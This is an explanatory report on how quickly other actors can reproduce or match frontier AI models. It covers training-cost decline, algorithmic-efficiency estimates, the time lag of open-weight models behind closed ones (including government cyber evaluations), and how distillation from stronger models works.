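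A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved partway through training. Another team can use checkpoints to compare its own run with the original at the same point, or to start from the middle and change what comes next. Training logs help an inexperienced team tell ordinary fluctuations from signs that a run is about to fail. A team with only the final weights can use and fine-tune the model, but it would have to guess how the developer trained it.

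These releases provide data, methods and some of what engineers would otherwise learn from experience. They don't provide chips, and the largest Olmo 3 model has about a ninetieth as many parameters as Kimi K3. Olmo 3's developers say its 32-billion-parameter reasoning model narrows the gap to the best open-weight models of similar size, including Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B, with a sixth of the training tokens. Epoch AI points out that the process included distillation, so part of the saving may come from another developer's model.

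### Can AI agents replace the missing engineers?

AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by running commands and reading the results, now do some of the work for which experienced engineers were scarce. *Singularity-Bench* (Zhou, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can run a training project themselves. The researchers gave 11 agents twelve hours on four Nvidia GB300 chips to design and train a language model from scratch. Each agent had a basic training program, eight million web documents and no internet access. For comparison, the researchers trained a small OLMo 2 model by its published recipe, with the same hardware and time limit.

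They scored the models on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts unfamiliar text, so lower is better. The OLMo 2 recipe scored 14.17. Four of the 11 agents beat it, and the best, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, scored 12.77 for about $45 in model fees. The three best agents all trained smaller models on fewer tokens than the OLMo 2 recipe did.

Kimi K3 was the only open-weight model to beat the recipe, with a score of 13.60, so anyone who copies K3 gets some help with training their own model. But K3 beat the recipe only when it issued commands through Anthropic's Claude Code. With OpenAI's equivalent, Codex, it scored 14.43.

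The OLMo 2 comparison run took about 2.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP by the six-operations rule, less than a thousandth of GPT-3's training compute. It also ran on one machine, so the agents didn't have to coordinate thousands of chips, which was much of the difficulty of large runs in 2022.

Many agents had trouble choosing data. In another task, Zhou and colleagues had agents continue training a one-billion-parameter model before a fixed final phase, with far more public data available than they could use. Opus 5.5 scored 0.319, well above the human recipe's 0.175. But five agents did worse than a mixture with equal shares of every dataset, and four did worse than skipping the extra training.

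OpenAI's agents also have uneven results on everyday research work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on November 18, reports that the agents completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks on inference. A small team lacks people to watch a run overnight, so the 79% success rate matters more for reproduction than the average does.

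AI agents still need human help with longer jobs. OpenAI said in September that more than half of the successful tasks that took its agents four to eight hours required at least one human intervention, according to Fortune (2026). People also chose the research priorities and decided which results to pursue. METR found a similar weakness when it asked models to design new AI evaluations. Its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). These weaknesses may matter less for reproducing a model than for inventing one, since a reproducer already knows what it is trying to build and can test whether it has succeeded.

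People also do the engineering itself faster with newer agents than with older ones. In a pilot described in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a fine-tuning program. Those who worked with Anthropic's Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as those with the older Opus 4.6 got in eight. The pilot only compared the two models, so it doesn't measure how much either one helps compared with working alone.

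All this makes engineering experience less of an obstacle than it was for GPT-3, at least for small and medium-sized runs. It helps much less with compute. Fortune reports that OpenAI's researchers were each running more experiments in mid-August than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025, and every experiment needs chips. A team that fills its empty engineering posts with agents will probably run out of compute sooner.

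## How fast does the cost of matching a fixed capability fall?

The cost of training a program to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test collection, with 93% accuracy fell from more than $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021, according to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023). It fell by a factor of almost four each year. Meta's OPT-175B and the $40 retraining of GPT-2 suggest that language models also get cheaper to reproduce. An actor that can't afford to match a model today may therefore be able to afford it later, and how soon depends on how fast the cost falls.

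### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz and colleagues describe training as two conversions. Hardware price performance, f_h, converts an investment of i dollars into an amount of compute. Algorithmic efficiency, f_a, converts that compute into performance, p:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Performance here means something directly measurable, such as how accurately a model predicts text. A capability is something the model can do in practice, such as solving coding problems. Pilz and colleagues assume a model gains a capability when its performance passes some threshold.

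Chips get cheaper and methods get better, so the same investment buys higher performance each year. This is the performance effect. If performance also rises smoothly with spending, a smaller budget must now be enough to buy last year's performance. This is the access effect. Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe (2020) first derived both effects in *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency*, for training data instead of compute.

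Suppose a capability costs $100 million today and the cost falls tenfold each year. A large company with $100 million can have it now, a smaller one with $10 million has to wait a year, and a research group with $100,000 has to wait three. By then, the large company's $100 million buys as much as $100 billion would today. Small actors reach the old capability, but costs fall for everyone, so whoever spends the most still has the best model.

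The lead can shrink if there is a ceiling on useful performance. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so spending more now barely improves performance on that task, and anyone can catch up. In a contest such as algorithmic trading, however, even a tiny lead may be worth a lot.

Leading developers also increase their budgets. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, estimate that the cost of the leading edge grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 per year. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's total spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. The cost of matching an old capability is therefore falling while the cost of the best current model rises.

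In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner uses this to distinguish two kinds of policy target. A policy aimed at the frontier covers whichever models are most capable at the time, and it can focus on the few developers with enormous computing clusters. A policy aimed at a fixed capability, such as being able to help a novice hack the US power grid, has to cover more actors every year, because the capability keeps getting cheaper even if the frontier stays out of reach for most of them.

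### How fast hardware and algorithms improve

The rate of hardware improvement is fairly well established. Pilz and colleagues report that the price performance of AI chips doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021, or about 1.4× a year. Chips that work with less precise numbers gave up to a further tenfold gain, but precision can't fall indefinitely.

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress as the yearly fall in the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. This rate is hard to estimate precisely. The term "algorithmic progress" is slightly misleading, because the measured gains include those from better training data.

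Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, first combined 38 benchmarks into a single capability score, so that they could compare models that had never taken the same tests. They then assumed that capability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute:

capability = k × ln(compute) + b

The slope k measures how much extra compute helps, and b measures the quality of the algorithms and data. The estimate of k comes from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because the models within each generation shared a training recipe and differed mainly in size. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of about 6 a year (e^(0.297/0.168)).

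The estimate is most vulnerable to errors in k, because k appears in an exponent. The slope from Llama 2 gives 4× a year, while the slope from Llama 3.1 gives 20×. Ho and colleagues give an overall range of 1× to 50× and don't know why Llama 3.1 differs so much.

In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher of MIRI, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced AI, measured the access effect more directly. For each of several capability levels, he picked out the models that had reached it with less compute than any earlier model and fitted a line through them. Between 2023 and 2025, the compute needed to reach a given level fell 16-fold a year by the median estimate and almost 60-fold by a weighted average. Estimates for individual levels ranged from 2-fold to about 30,000-fold a year, and some were based on only two models. A commenter objected that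 wasteful models such as xAI's Grok 3 inflate the result, since they are easy to match with less compute. When Scher excluded Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, the average dropped to 44-fold but the median hardly changed. His guess for the following year was 20-fold, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 200-fold.

Scher's estimate is higher than that of Ho and colleagues partly because Scher counted any model that reached the capability level, including the distilled models that Ho and colleagues left out. Scher's measure is more relevant to a follower. But distillation needs a stronger model to learn from, so it can make an existing capability cheaper to reach (an access effect) with little or no improvement at the frontier (a performance effect).

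Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) reviews these and other estimates and gives a tentative best guess of 10× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. It also shows how easily the data can mislead. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. Repeating that fivefold gain every month for a year would give a gain of 5^12, or about 240 million.

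The same essay makes a more cautious comparison between GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b, a small model that OpenAI released in 2025. The two used about the same training compute, but gpt-oss-20b did substantially better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Epoch AI estimates from this an efficiency gain of 2× to 5× a year for pretraining alone.

Several published figures are around 3× or 4× a year, but they agree partly by coincidence. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that they don't all measure the same thing. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed about 4× for training efficiency, while a 3× estimate based on the prices of open models measures the efficiency of running them.

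### Gains that need a large training run

All these estimates assume that an algorithmic improvement cuts costs by the same proportion for everyone. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found that some of the most important improvements cut costs by a greater proportion in larger training runs.

They trained small models of two designs: the Transformer, which almost all current language models use, and the LSTM, which came before it. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. They extended the two curves to about 10²² FLOP, the compute of a typical notable model in 2023, and estimated that the switch to early Transformers had cut the compute needed by a factor of 352. Training on more text, after DeepMind found that developers had been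 using too little, cut it by another factor of 3.7, and this saving also grows with scale. The other improvements they counted cut it by a combined factor of only 2.6.

Together, these gains multiply to about 3,360×, or 2.1× a year from 2012 to 2023. Gundlach and colleagues estimate algorithmic progress at perhaps 20× over a decade for a very small training run of 10¹⁶ FLOP. Hardware improved by 32× in the same time.

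Epoch AI points out that the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude, and the trend could change anywhere in that range. But Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* argues that Gundlach and colleagues may have understated the effect, because they credited mixture-of-experts designs, like Kimi K3's, with a constant 2× saving. Forethought cites two other studies that found savings of 7× and 20×, which kept growing with compute.

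*Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) measured gains directly in small training runs of up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, using public recipes and datasets from different years between 2019 and 2025. Newer datasets cut the compute needed by a factor of 12 and newer recipes by a factor of 3.7. Using both together gave a gain of 1.57× a year. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach) reports a similar 1.6× a year with data and model size fixed.

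The lowest rates, though, apply more to a hobbyist's budget than to a startup's. At the 2022 chip prices in Cottier's study, 10¹⁹ FLOP costs less than $100, while $1 million buys roughly 10²³ FLOP at ordinary utilization. Slower decline still affects the startup to some extent, because as a capability gets cheaper, the run needed to match it gets smaller, and new methods that work best at large scale reduce its cost less. The decline would then slow as the cost came within reach of the smallest budgets.

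Better data may partly offset this. Patel and Han suggest that selecting data carefully helps small models most, because they have little capacity to spare for useless text, while large models can absorb almost anything. If so, data improvements favor the access effect, even though some of the best-known architectural improvements don't.

Past rates also include savings that a follower trying to match a current model can't repeat, such as the switch from LSTMs to Transformers, the largest single saving in the study by Gundlach and colleagues. The other savings in the study total about 10×, or about 1.5× a year over the six years from 2017 to 2023. That figure leaves out better data and post-training, which have probably contributed a great deal since then, so it is more a caution against extrapolating old trends than a forecast.

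### How long a follower has to wait

If matching a capability costs C today and the cost falls by a factor of g each year, it will cost C ÷ g^t after t years. An actor with a budget of B can afford it when that equals B. Solving for t gives:

t = ln(C/B) ÷ ln(g)

If costs fall threefold a year, an actor with $1 million would have to wait ln(100) ÷ ln(3), or about 4.2 years, to match a capability that costs $100 million today. If costs fall tenfold a year, the wait is 2 years.

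Because g covers both algorithms and hardware, the rates above have to be multiplied by about 1.4. The table shows the results for the same hundredfold gap.

| Algorithmic rate | Algorithms, per year | With hardware, per year | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| No improvement at all | 1× | 1.4× | 13.3 years |
| Patel and Han, small runs | 1.57× | 2.2× | 5.8 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues, 2023 compute | 2.1× | 3.0× | 4.2 years |
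| Ho and colleagues | 6× | 8.5× | 2.2 years |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10× | 14× | 1.7 years |
| MIRI, overall guess | 20× | 28× | 1.4 years |

The wait varies proportionally less than g does. Epoch AI's wide interval of 2× to 50× gives waits of about 4.4 years and 1.1 years once hardware is included. At the fast end, even a large error in g changes the wait by only a few months. Errors matter much more at the slow end, so the dispute over scale is more important than the dispute over whether the rate is 10× or 20×.

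Having a budget of $10 million instead of $1 million shortens the wait by only about two years at g = 3 and one year at g = 10. A growing budget shortens the wait in the same way as falling costs. If costs fall threefold a year and the actor triples its budget every year, the ratio of cost to budget falls ninefold a year and the wait drops from 4.2 years to 2.1.

The same formula shows how a leader can increase its lead. If the best model costs $100 million this year and the leader triples its spending, next year's best model will cost $300 million. An actor that still has $1 million will have to wait 5.2 years after that model appears to match it if g = 3, or 2.5 years if g = 10. So the wait grows with each new frontier model, even though any given capability keeps getting cheaper to match.

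None of this applies once somebody publishes the weights of a model with the capability. A follower then only has to download and start the model, which took about 45 minutes for Hyperstack's copy of Kimi K3. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, so a follower that would need two to four years to train an equivalent may be able to download one sooner.

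### How well the assumptions hold

In the simple version of the model, every actor has the same methods, which Pilz and colleagues acknowledge isn't true. OpenAI published GPT-2's architecture and training methods in 2019 but almost nothing comparable about GPT-4 in 2023, and companies such as Google and Amazon also design their own chips. The effect on the wait depends on whether followers eventually learn the secret methods. If each method reaches them a year late, the wait grows by at most about a year. If they never learn the methods and find nothing equivalent, g falls towards the hardware rate and the wait approaches the 13 years in the first row of the table.

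The second case seems unlikely. Researchers change jobs, and knowing that something is possible encourages others to work it out. But Epoch AI doubts that followers gain much on the leaders this way, because ideas and researchers move in both directions. Even a laboratory that understood a new method on the day of its release might need three months for the training run. Scher's estimate already reflects some of this delay, since it uses models that followers trained. The estimate would be too optimistic if laboratories have become more secretive since 2025.

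Another assumption is that followers have enough data. For pretraining, they can use public collections, which have been improving quickly. But most of the datasets that Patel and Han tested were selected from the same stock of web pages, Common Crawl, so the gains from better filtering are limited. Post-training data is harder to get. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including practice environments in which models learn by trial and error. The formula covers only compute, and the price of such data may not fall at the same rate.

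Compute seems to be the main determinant of who can compete at the frontier. Epoch AI thinks better methods, copied ideas and distillation together probably can't make up for a tenfold disadvantage in compute. But compute is a much less reliable guide to how capable a particular model will be, as Grok 3 shows, and a follower's staff may waste much of the compute they buy. B should therefore include only the money left for the final training run. If a team with $1 million spends two-thirds of it on experiments and failed attempts, as Cottier's typical project would, the wait rises from 4.2 years to 5.2 at g = 3, and from 2 years to 2.5 at g = 10.

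Benchmark scores can make the cost of a capability appear to fall faster than it does. Developers can train newer models specifically to do well on popular tests, and test questions leak into training data over time. With reasoning models, a follower may also spend less on training but more each time it uses the model.

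## How far behind are open-weight models, and what does the lag measure?

On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model performed about as well as the best closed model from three months earlier. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured this on an index that the testing company Artificial Analysis publishes to compare models over time. The three-month lag is much shorter than the two to four years a follower with $1 million might need to match a $100 million model, because it depends only on the fastest developer willing to publish its weights.

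### How to calculate a lag

Raschka measures an open-weight model's lag at release as the time from the first day a publicly available closed model scored at least as high to the day the open-weight model's weights became public. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached on September 1. Moonshot published the weights on November 4, so the lag at release was 64 days.

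After that, the lag grows by a day every day until somebody publishes a better open-weight model. By December 3 it was 93 days. A lag at release is therefore shorter than the average lag over a year, and in many arguments about whether open models are catching up, people compare one with the other. Raschka's other lags at release are 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 175 for Amazon's Ergo, which came out on December 1.

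This calculation covers only the levels that open models have already reached. Claude Fable 5.2 led the index with 368 on December 3, and nobody knows yet how long an open model will take to match it. If open developers slowed down sharply, the first sign would be that the current lag kept growing.

Scores are also noisy, so the measured lag depends on what counts as a match. Raschka's 71-day lag for Llama 3.1 405B is counted from the release of OpenAI's GPT-4o in May 2024. Epoch AI rated the same Llama model on par with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released only 33 days before it, because Epoch treats scores as tied unless the difference is statistically significant.

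### Estimates from general indexes

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks. In October 2025, Epoch AI reported that open-weight models had trailed by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023 (90% interval: 1.1 to 5.3 months). In May 2026, it put the average since January at four months, or 8 index points, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11 points. Eight points is about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out eight months apart.

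The increase from three months to four is weak evidence that the gap is widening. Four months is well inside the earlier estimate's interval, and the method changed from averaging the lag over levels of capability to averaging it over days.

The rule for ties makes a bigger difference. In its May estimate, Epoch AI counted an open model as caught up if it beat the closed one in at least 5% of resampled sets of benchmark results. If Epoch AI had required the open model to have a higher score, the average lag would have been six months.

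Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives about 4.4 months, based on METR's measurements of how long a task AI models can complete. METR measures a task's length by the time it takes a person, and a model's time horizon is the length at which it succeeds half the time. The time horizon of closed models doubles about every 5.5 months, so the lag can be converted into a difference in ability:

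ratio of time horizons = 2^(lag ÷ doubling time) = 2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5) ≈ 1.74

At a given moment, the best closed models can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as the best open ones can. If the doubling time fell to three months and the lag stayed at 4.4 months, the ratio would rise to about 2.8. When progress speeds up, the gap in ability can therefore grow even if the lag in months stays the same.

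### Government tests and cyber capabilities

Two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also test open-weight models. In spring 2026, CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading US models, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, summarized CAISI's result as showing a growing gap. But in June the Chinese company Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, released GLM-5.2. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model's overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, which was only six months older.

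AISI and CAISI pay particular attention to hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested models on 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, with five attempts at each. It also had the models attack simulated company networks. One network, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps in sequence, which would take a human expert about 20 hours.

| Open-weight model | Test | Performs like | Lag |
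|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI, overall (from Digital Watch) | – | 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI, narrow cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, overall | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, cyber | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, narrow cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, simulated networks | Claude Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |

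In AISI's internal tests of open models from January to September 2025, the lag in cyber capabilities was six to ten months, so it seems to have shortened. AISI considers its results on simulated networks weaker evidence than its results on narrow tasks, because it has fewer networks than tasks.

In October, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, for Epoch AI) estimated that Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, lagged by six to seven months. Some of the increase from GLM-5.2's four months is probably due to the time between GLM-5.3's release and the estimate. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes GLM-5.3 as level with the top closed models "from 6-7 months ago", which suggests that Epoch AI counted back from October. GLM-5.3 was already available by August 21, when *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) discussed it. If Epoch AI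 did count from October, the model's lag at release was at least eight weeks shorter, or about five months or less.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares K3 with other models but does not give a lag in months. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. The best closed models achieved the most serious outcome, running any code the attacker chooses, on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, while K3 achieved it on none.

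On The Last Ones, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best US models. But K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two best closed models completed it in six and seven. An attacker who can make ten attempts may care more about that one success than the average. The simulated network had no active defenders, though, and a failed attempt on a real company could set off alarms.

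### Why the estimates disagree

Open-weight models tend to lag further behind on private tests, whose questions developers can't see, than on public ones. Across 17 benchmarks examined in 2026, they trailed by roughly four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. The most likely explanation is that developers of open models train more heavily for public tests or don't fully remove the test questions from their training data.

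Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI tested the model on PortBench, an unpublished benchmark in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language. GLM-5.2 scored 41.7%, compared with 60.7% for Opus 4.8 and 78.0% for GPT-5.5. CAISI says it was also significantly less capable than the older Opus 4.6.

Training to the test can't be the whole explanation, because some public benchmarks have become too easy. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% and Opus 4.8 scored 90.9%. On CAISI's three mathematics tests, every model scored at least 95%. Scores this high leave little room for a better model to stand out. On ExploitBench, which is public but still hard, GLM-5.2 was far behind. Tests that are both hard and private are therefore better for measuring the gap.

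Private tests can also overstate the gap. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it did not run them through their developers' own services or tune its setup to suit them. CAISI took more care with GLM-5.2, running the model on its own servers and reproducing two of Z.ai's published scores to check for errors.

The lag also varies by domain, but evaluators disagree about where open models are weakest. CAISI found a shorter lag for GLM-5.2 in cyber capabilities than overall, whereas Epoch AI's October estimate for cyber is longer than its May estimate for general capabilities. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on a test of visual and spatial reasoning about assembling IKEA furniture.

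Comparisons made at K3's launch were more flattering. It beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at building the visible parts of websites in Arena's tests, according to *China just erased America's AI lead* (Axios, 2026). But K3 beat Fable 5 on only 12 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot itself published, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). Axios's headline is much stronger than these results justify.

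The choice of index can change the conclusion even when one company does all the testing. Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, fitted a line to the lag on Artificial Analysis's main index in June and projected that the lag would reach zero on December 3. When he did the same for 18 of the company's benchmarks, the average lag was flat at just under five months. The flat trend has been the better predictor, since Raschka found a lag of 93 days on December 3.

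CAISI's comparisons also don't account for refusals, which matter to some users. It tested the US models with some safeguards switched off to measure their full abilities, but the public versions may refuse to help with an attack. GLM-5.2 never refused on ten exploit-development tasks, so for a customer who wants that kind of help, the practical lag may be shorter than four months.

### Reproduction plus a decision to publish

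Suppose a closed model comes out today. Each other developer i needs R_i months to match it and then waits D_i months before publishing the weights. If it never publishes them, D_i is infinite. The lag is the smallest total among all the developers:

lag = min (R_i + D_i)

Suppose four developers would match the model after two, three, five and nine months. The fastest keeps its weights private and the other three publish theirs immediately, so the lag is three months. If the second-fastest also kept its weights private, the lag would rise to five months, although every developer would be as capable as before. If the fastest published its weights, the lag would fall to two months without anyone getting faster.

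In April 2026, Meta, which had published the Llama models, released Muse Spark as a service without publishing its weights. In Epoch AI's data it scored 155.1, about the same as Claude Opus 4.6, which was two months old. Kimi K2.6, one of the strongest open-weight models of that month, scored 151.6, a level that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed five months earlier. If Meta had published Muse Spark's weights, the lag would have been about two months instead of five. The uncertainty ranges for the two scores overlap a lot, so the exact numbers are only a rough guide.

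In a similar case in August 2025, OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b when it clearly already knew how to build a better model. Two days later it released GPT-5, which scored about nine points higher, and kept its weights closed. That gap is slightly larger than the average gap between open and closed models in early 2026.

The publication delay can be a small part of the lag when a developer wants to publish, as Moonshot's releases show. Moonshot unveiled K3 about ten days before releasing the weights. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, reported the same pattern in October, when Moonshot unveiled K3.1 Pro and promised to release the weights on November 4, 12 days later. So 52 days of K3.1 Pro's 64-day lag were spent reaching Fable 5.1's level. Moonshot did this by giving K3 more post-training, which is much quicker than training a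 new model from scratch. Training on closed models' outputs may also shorten this stage for some developers.

The lag also depends heavily on a few companies. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind on December 3, so a government agency that can't use Chinese models faced a 177-day lag. If Moonshot had kept K3.1 Pro private, the overall lag that day would have been between 93 and 177 days, depending on how well the other Chinese models scored. Moonshot's decision to release it may therefore have shortened the overall lag by up to 84 days.

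For these reasons, the lag is a very poor measure of how long a typical university, startup or small government would need to train such a model alone. The lag would be the same even if they were years away from doing so. Once a capable developer publishes a model, these organizations can copy it if they have the hardware to run it. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the frontier within a year.

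The lag also doesn't show how useful a model's capabilities are. DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K3 were 130 and 95 days behind at release, a fairly small difference. But Cloutier and colleagues argue that nobody did economically valuable work with R1, while K3 and GLM-5.3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast. The claim about R1 is surely exaggerated, but the general point is right. The same three-month lag puts much more capable models into circulation when the frontier is stronger. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, despite lagging behind closed models, had turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the updates, for about $1,000 per version.

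### What could lengthen the lag

The most immediate risk to the pattern is that leading open developers could stop releasing their models' weights. Developers have often changed their release policies. Baidu used to favor closed models but released ERNIE 4.5 openly, citing DeepSeek's example. Alibaba moved the other way, offering Qwen 3.6 Plus only as a service in spring 2026. Meta argued for open models in 2024 but kept Muse Spark closed. According to Epoch AI, it then planned to "eventually" offer open versions of its new generation.

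In late 2026, several strong developers are publishing their models' weights. Moonshot and Z.ai have released those of successive flagship models, and Amazon has just released Ergo's. Mozilla's report also says that a major US laboratory returned to open weights during the summer, and that Washington debated a ban and decided against it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google still keep their best models closed, though OpenAI and Google have published the weights of smaller ones.

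Publishing a model's weights can make commercial sense for a company that lacks chips. Krywko points out that releasing K3 let other companies run it in their data centers when Moonshot's own were full. That incentive would weaken if Moonshot got enough chips to serve its customers itself. Today's open developers won't necessarily stay open out of principle.

A wider gap in compute would lengthen the reproduction part of the lag. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Epoch AI guesses that the overall compute gap has not changed much, and that this is why the lag has stayed fairly constant. But US companies are building enormous data centers, while export controls limit the chips Chinese companies can buy. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the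 United States and about 10% to China.

Leading laboratories can also run more copies of their best models to speed up their own research. In April, Epoch AI thought the gap between US and Chinese models was unlikely to narrow much within two or three years, though Chinese companies could rent or smuggle chips in the meantime. The general indexes don't show the gap widening so far, since K3.1 Pro's lag at release was shorter than K3's. But a compute advantage could take a year or more to show up in released models, so the shorter lag is only weak evidence that the gap won't widen.

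Finally, leaders could keep their best models to themselves. Published estimates would then understate the lag, because they measure it from a closed model's public release. Suppose a laboratory finishes a model in January and starts selling it in July, and an open developer matches it in October. The measured lag is three months, but the laboratory has had the capability for nine. Followers also couldn't study the model or train on its outputs before its release, so the real lag might grow while the measured lag stayed short.

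Anthropic's restricted model, Mythos Preview, is an example of what the estimates can miss. In CAISI's tests on ExploitBench, it scored 57.2%, GPT-5.5 scored 40.7% and GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%. AISI says Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both from April 2026, brought some of the largest jumps in cyber capability it has seen. AISI also warns that its four-to-seven-month estimate doesn't predict whether open models will repeat those jumps. Counting back six to seven months from Epoch AI's October estimate gives March or April, around when the jumps occurred, so it is still unclear whether GLM-5.3 has matched them.

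## How much does distillation shorten reproduction?

In April 2026, Epoch AI tentatively estimated that a follower can get close to a stronger model's broad capabilities with several times less compute if it trains on that model's outputs. A September advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), makes the much stronger claim that distillation is the core of how six Chinese companies develop their models. If that is right, the short lag of open-weight models depends heavily on access to American models. The available measurements fit Epoch AI's estimate better, but nobody has directly measured the effect on a frontier model.

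### How a student learns from a teacher

Developers use the word "distillation" for several methods, which need different kinds of access to the teacher.

| Method | What the teacher provides | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Matching probabilities | The probability of each possible next token | In practice, the weights |
| Imitating answers | Written answers, ideally with the reasoning behind them | Outputs only |
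| Correcting the student's attempts | The probability of each token the student wrote | In practice, the weights |
| Grading | A score or critique of the student's work | Outputs only |

A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. In the original form of distillation, from 2015, the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities. After the text "The capital of Australia is", for example, the teacher might give "Canberra" 90% and "Sydney" 6%. The teacher's written answer would contain only "Canberra", but the probabilities also show that "Sydney" is the most likely wrong answer, so the student learns more from each token.

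Anyone who has the weights can calculate these probabilities. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, who worked on Olmo 3, writes in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that companies selling access to closed models don't provide enough of the probabilities. He thinks "synthetic data" is a better name for what outsiders do with these models. *SODA* (2026), a paper on distilling from text alone, assumes that outsiders get only text from models such as GPT-5 and Claude.

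To train a student to imitate a teacher's answers, the student's developer collects prompts, has the teacher answer them, and fine-tunes the student to predict those answers. The teacher's reasoning is especially valuable. Lambert writes in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that the data would be very hard to train on without the reasoning. Developers of closed models usually hide the full reasoning, but anyone running an open-weight model such as Kimi K3 can read it.

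A student that only imitates finished answers gets no practice in recovering from its own mistakes. On-policy distillation addresses this by having the student write an answer and the teacher score each token. Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MOPD*, use this score:

score = ln(teacher's probability ÷ student's probability)

If the student gives a token a 50% probability and the teacher gives it 5%, the score is ln(0.05/0.5), or about −2.3, and training makes the student less likely to write that token there. If the teacher gives it 80%, the score is about +0.5. Ordinary reinforcement learning often gives one reward for a whole answer, so it provides much less information per attempt.

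Ma and colleagues trained separate copies of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model to specialize in mathematics, instruction following and software engineering, then used them to teach a single student. The student closed 94% of the gap between its starting scores and the specialists' scores with token-by-token correction, and 82% when it only imitated their written answers. In software engineering, the figures were 95% and 65%. Developers who can see only a closed model's text can't use token-by-token correction directly, and software engineering is one of the skills that the Chinese companies allegedly targeted.

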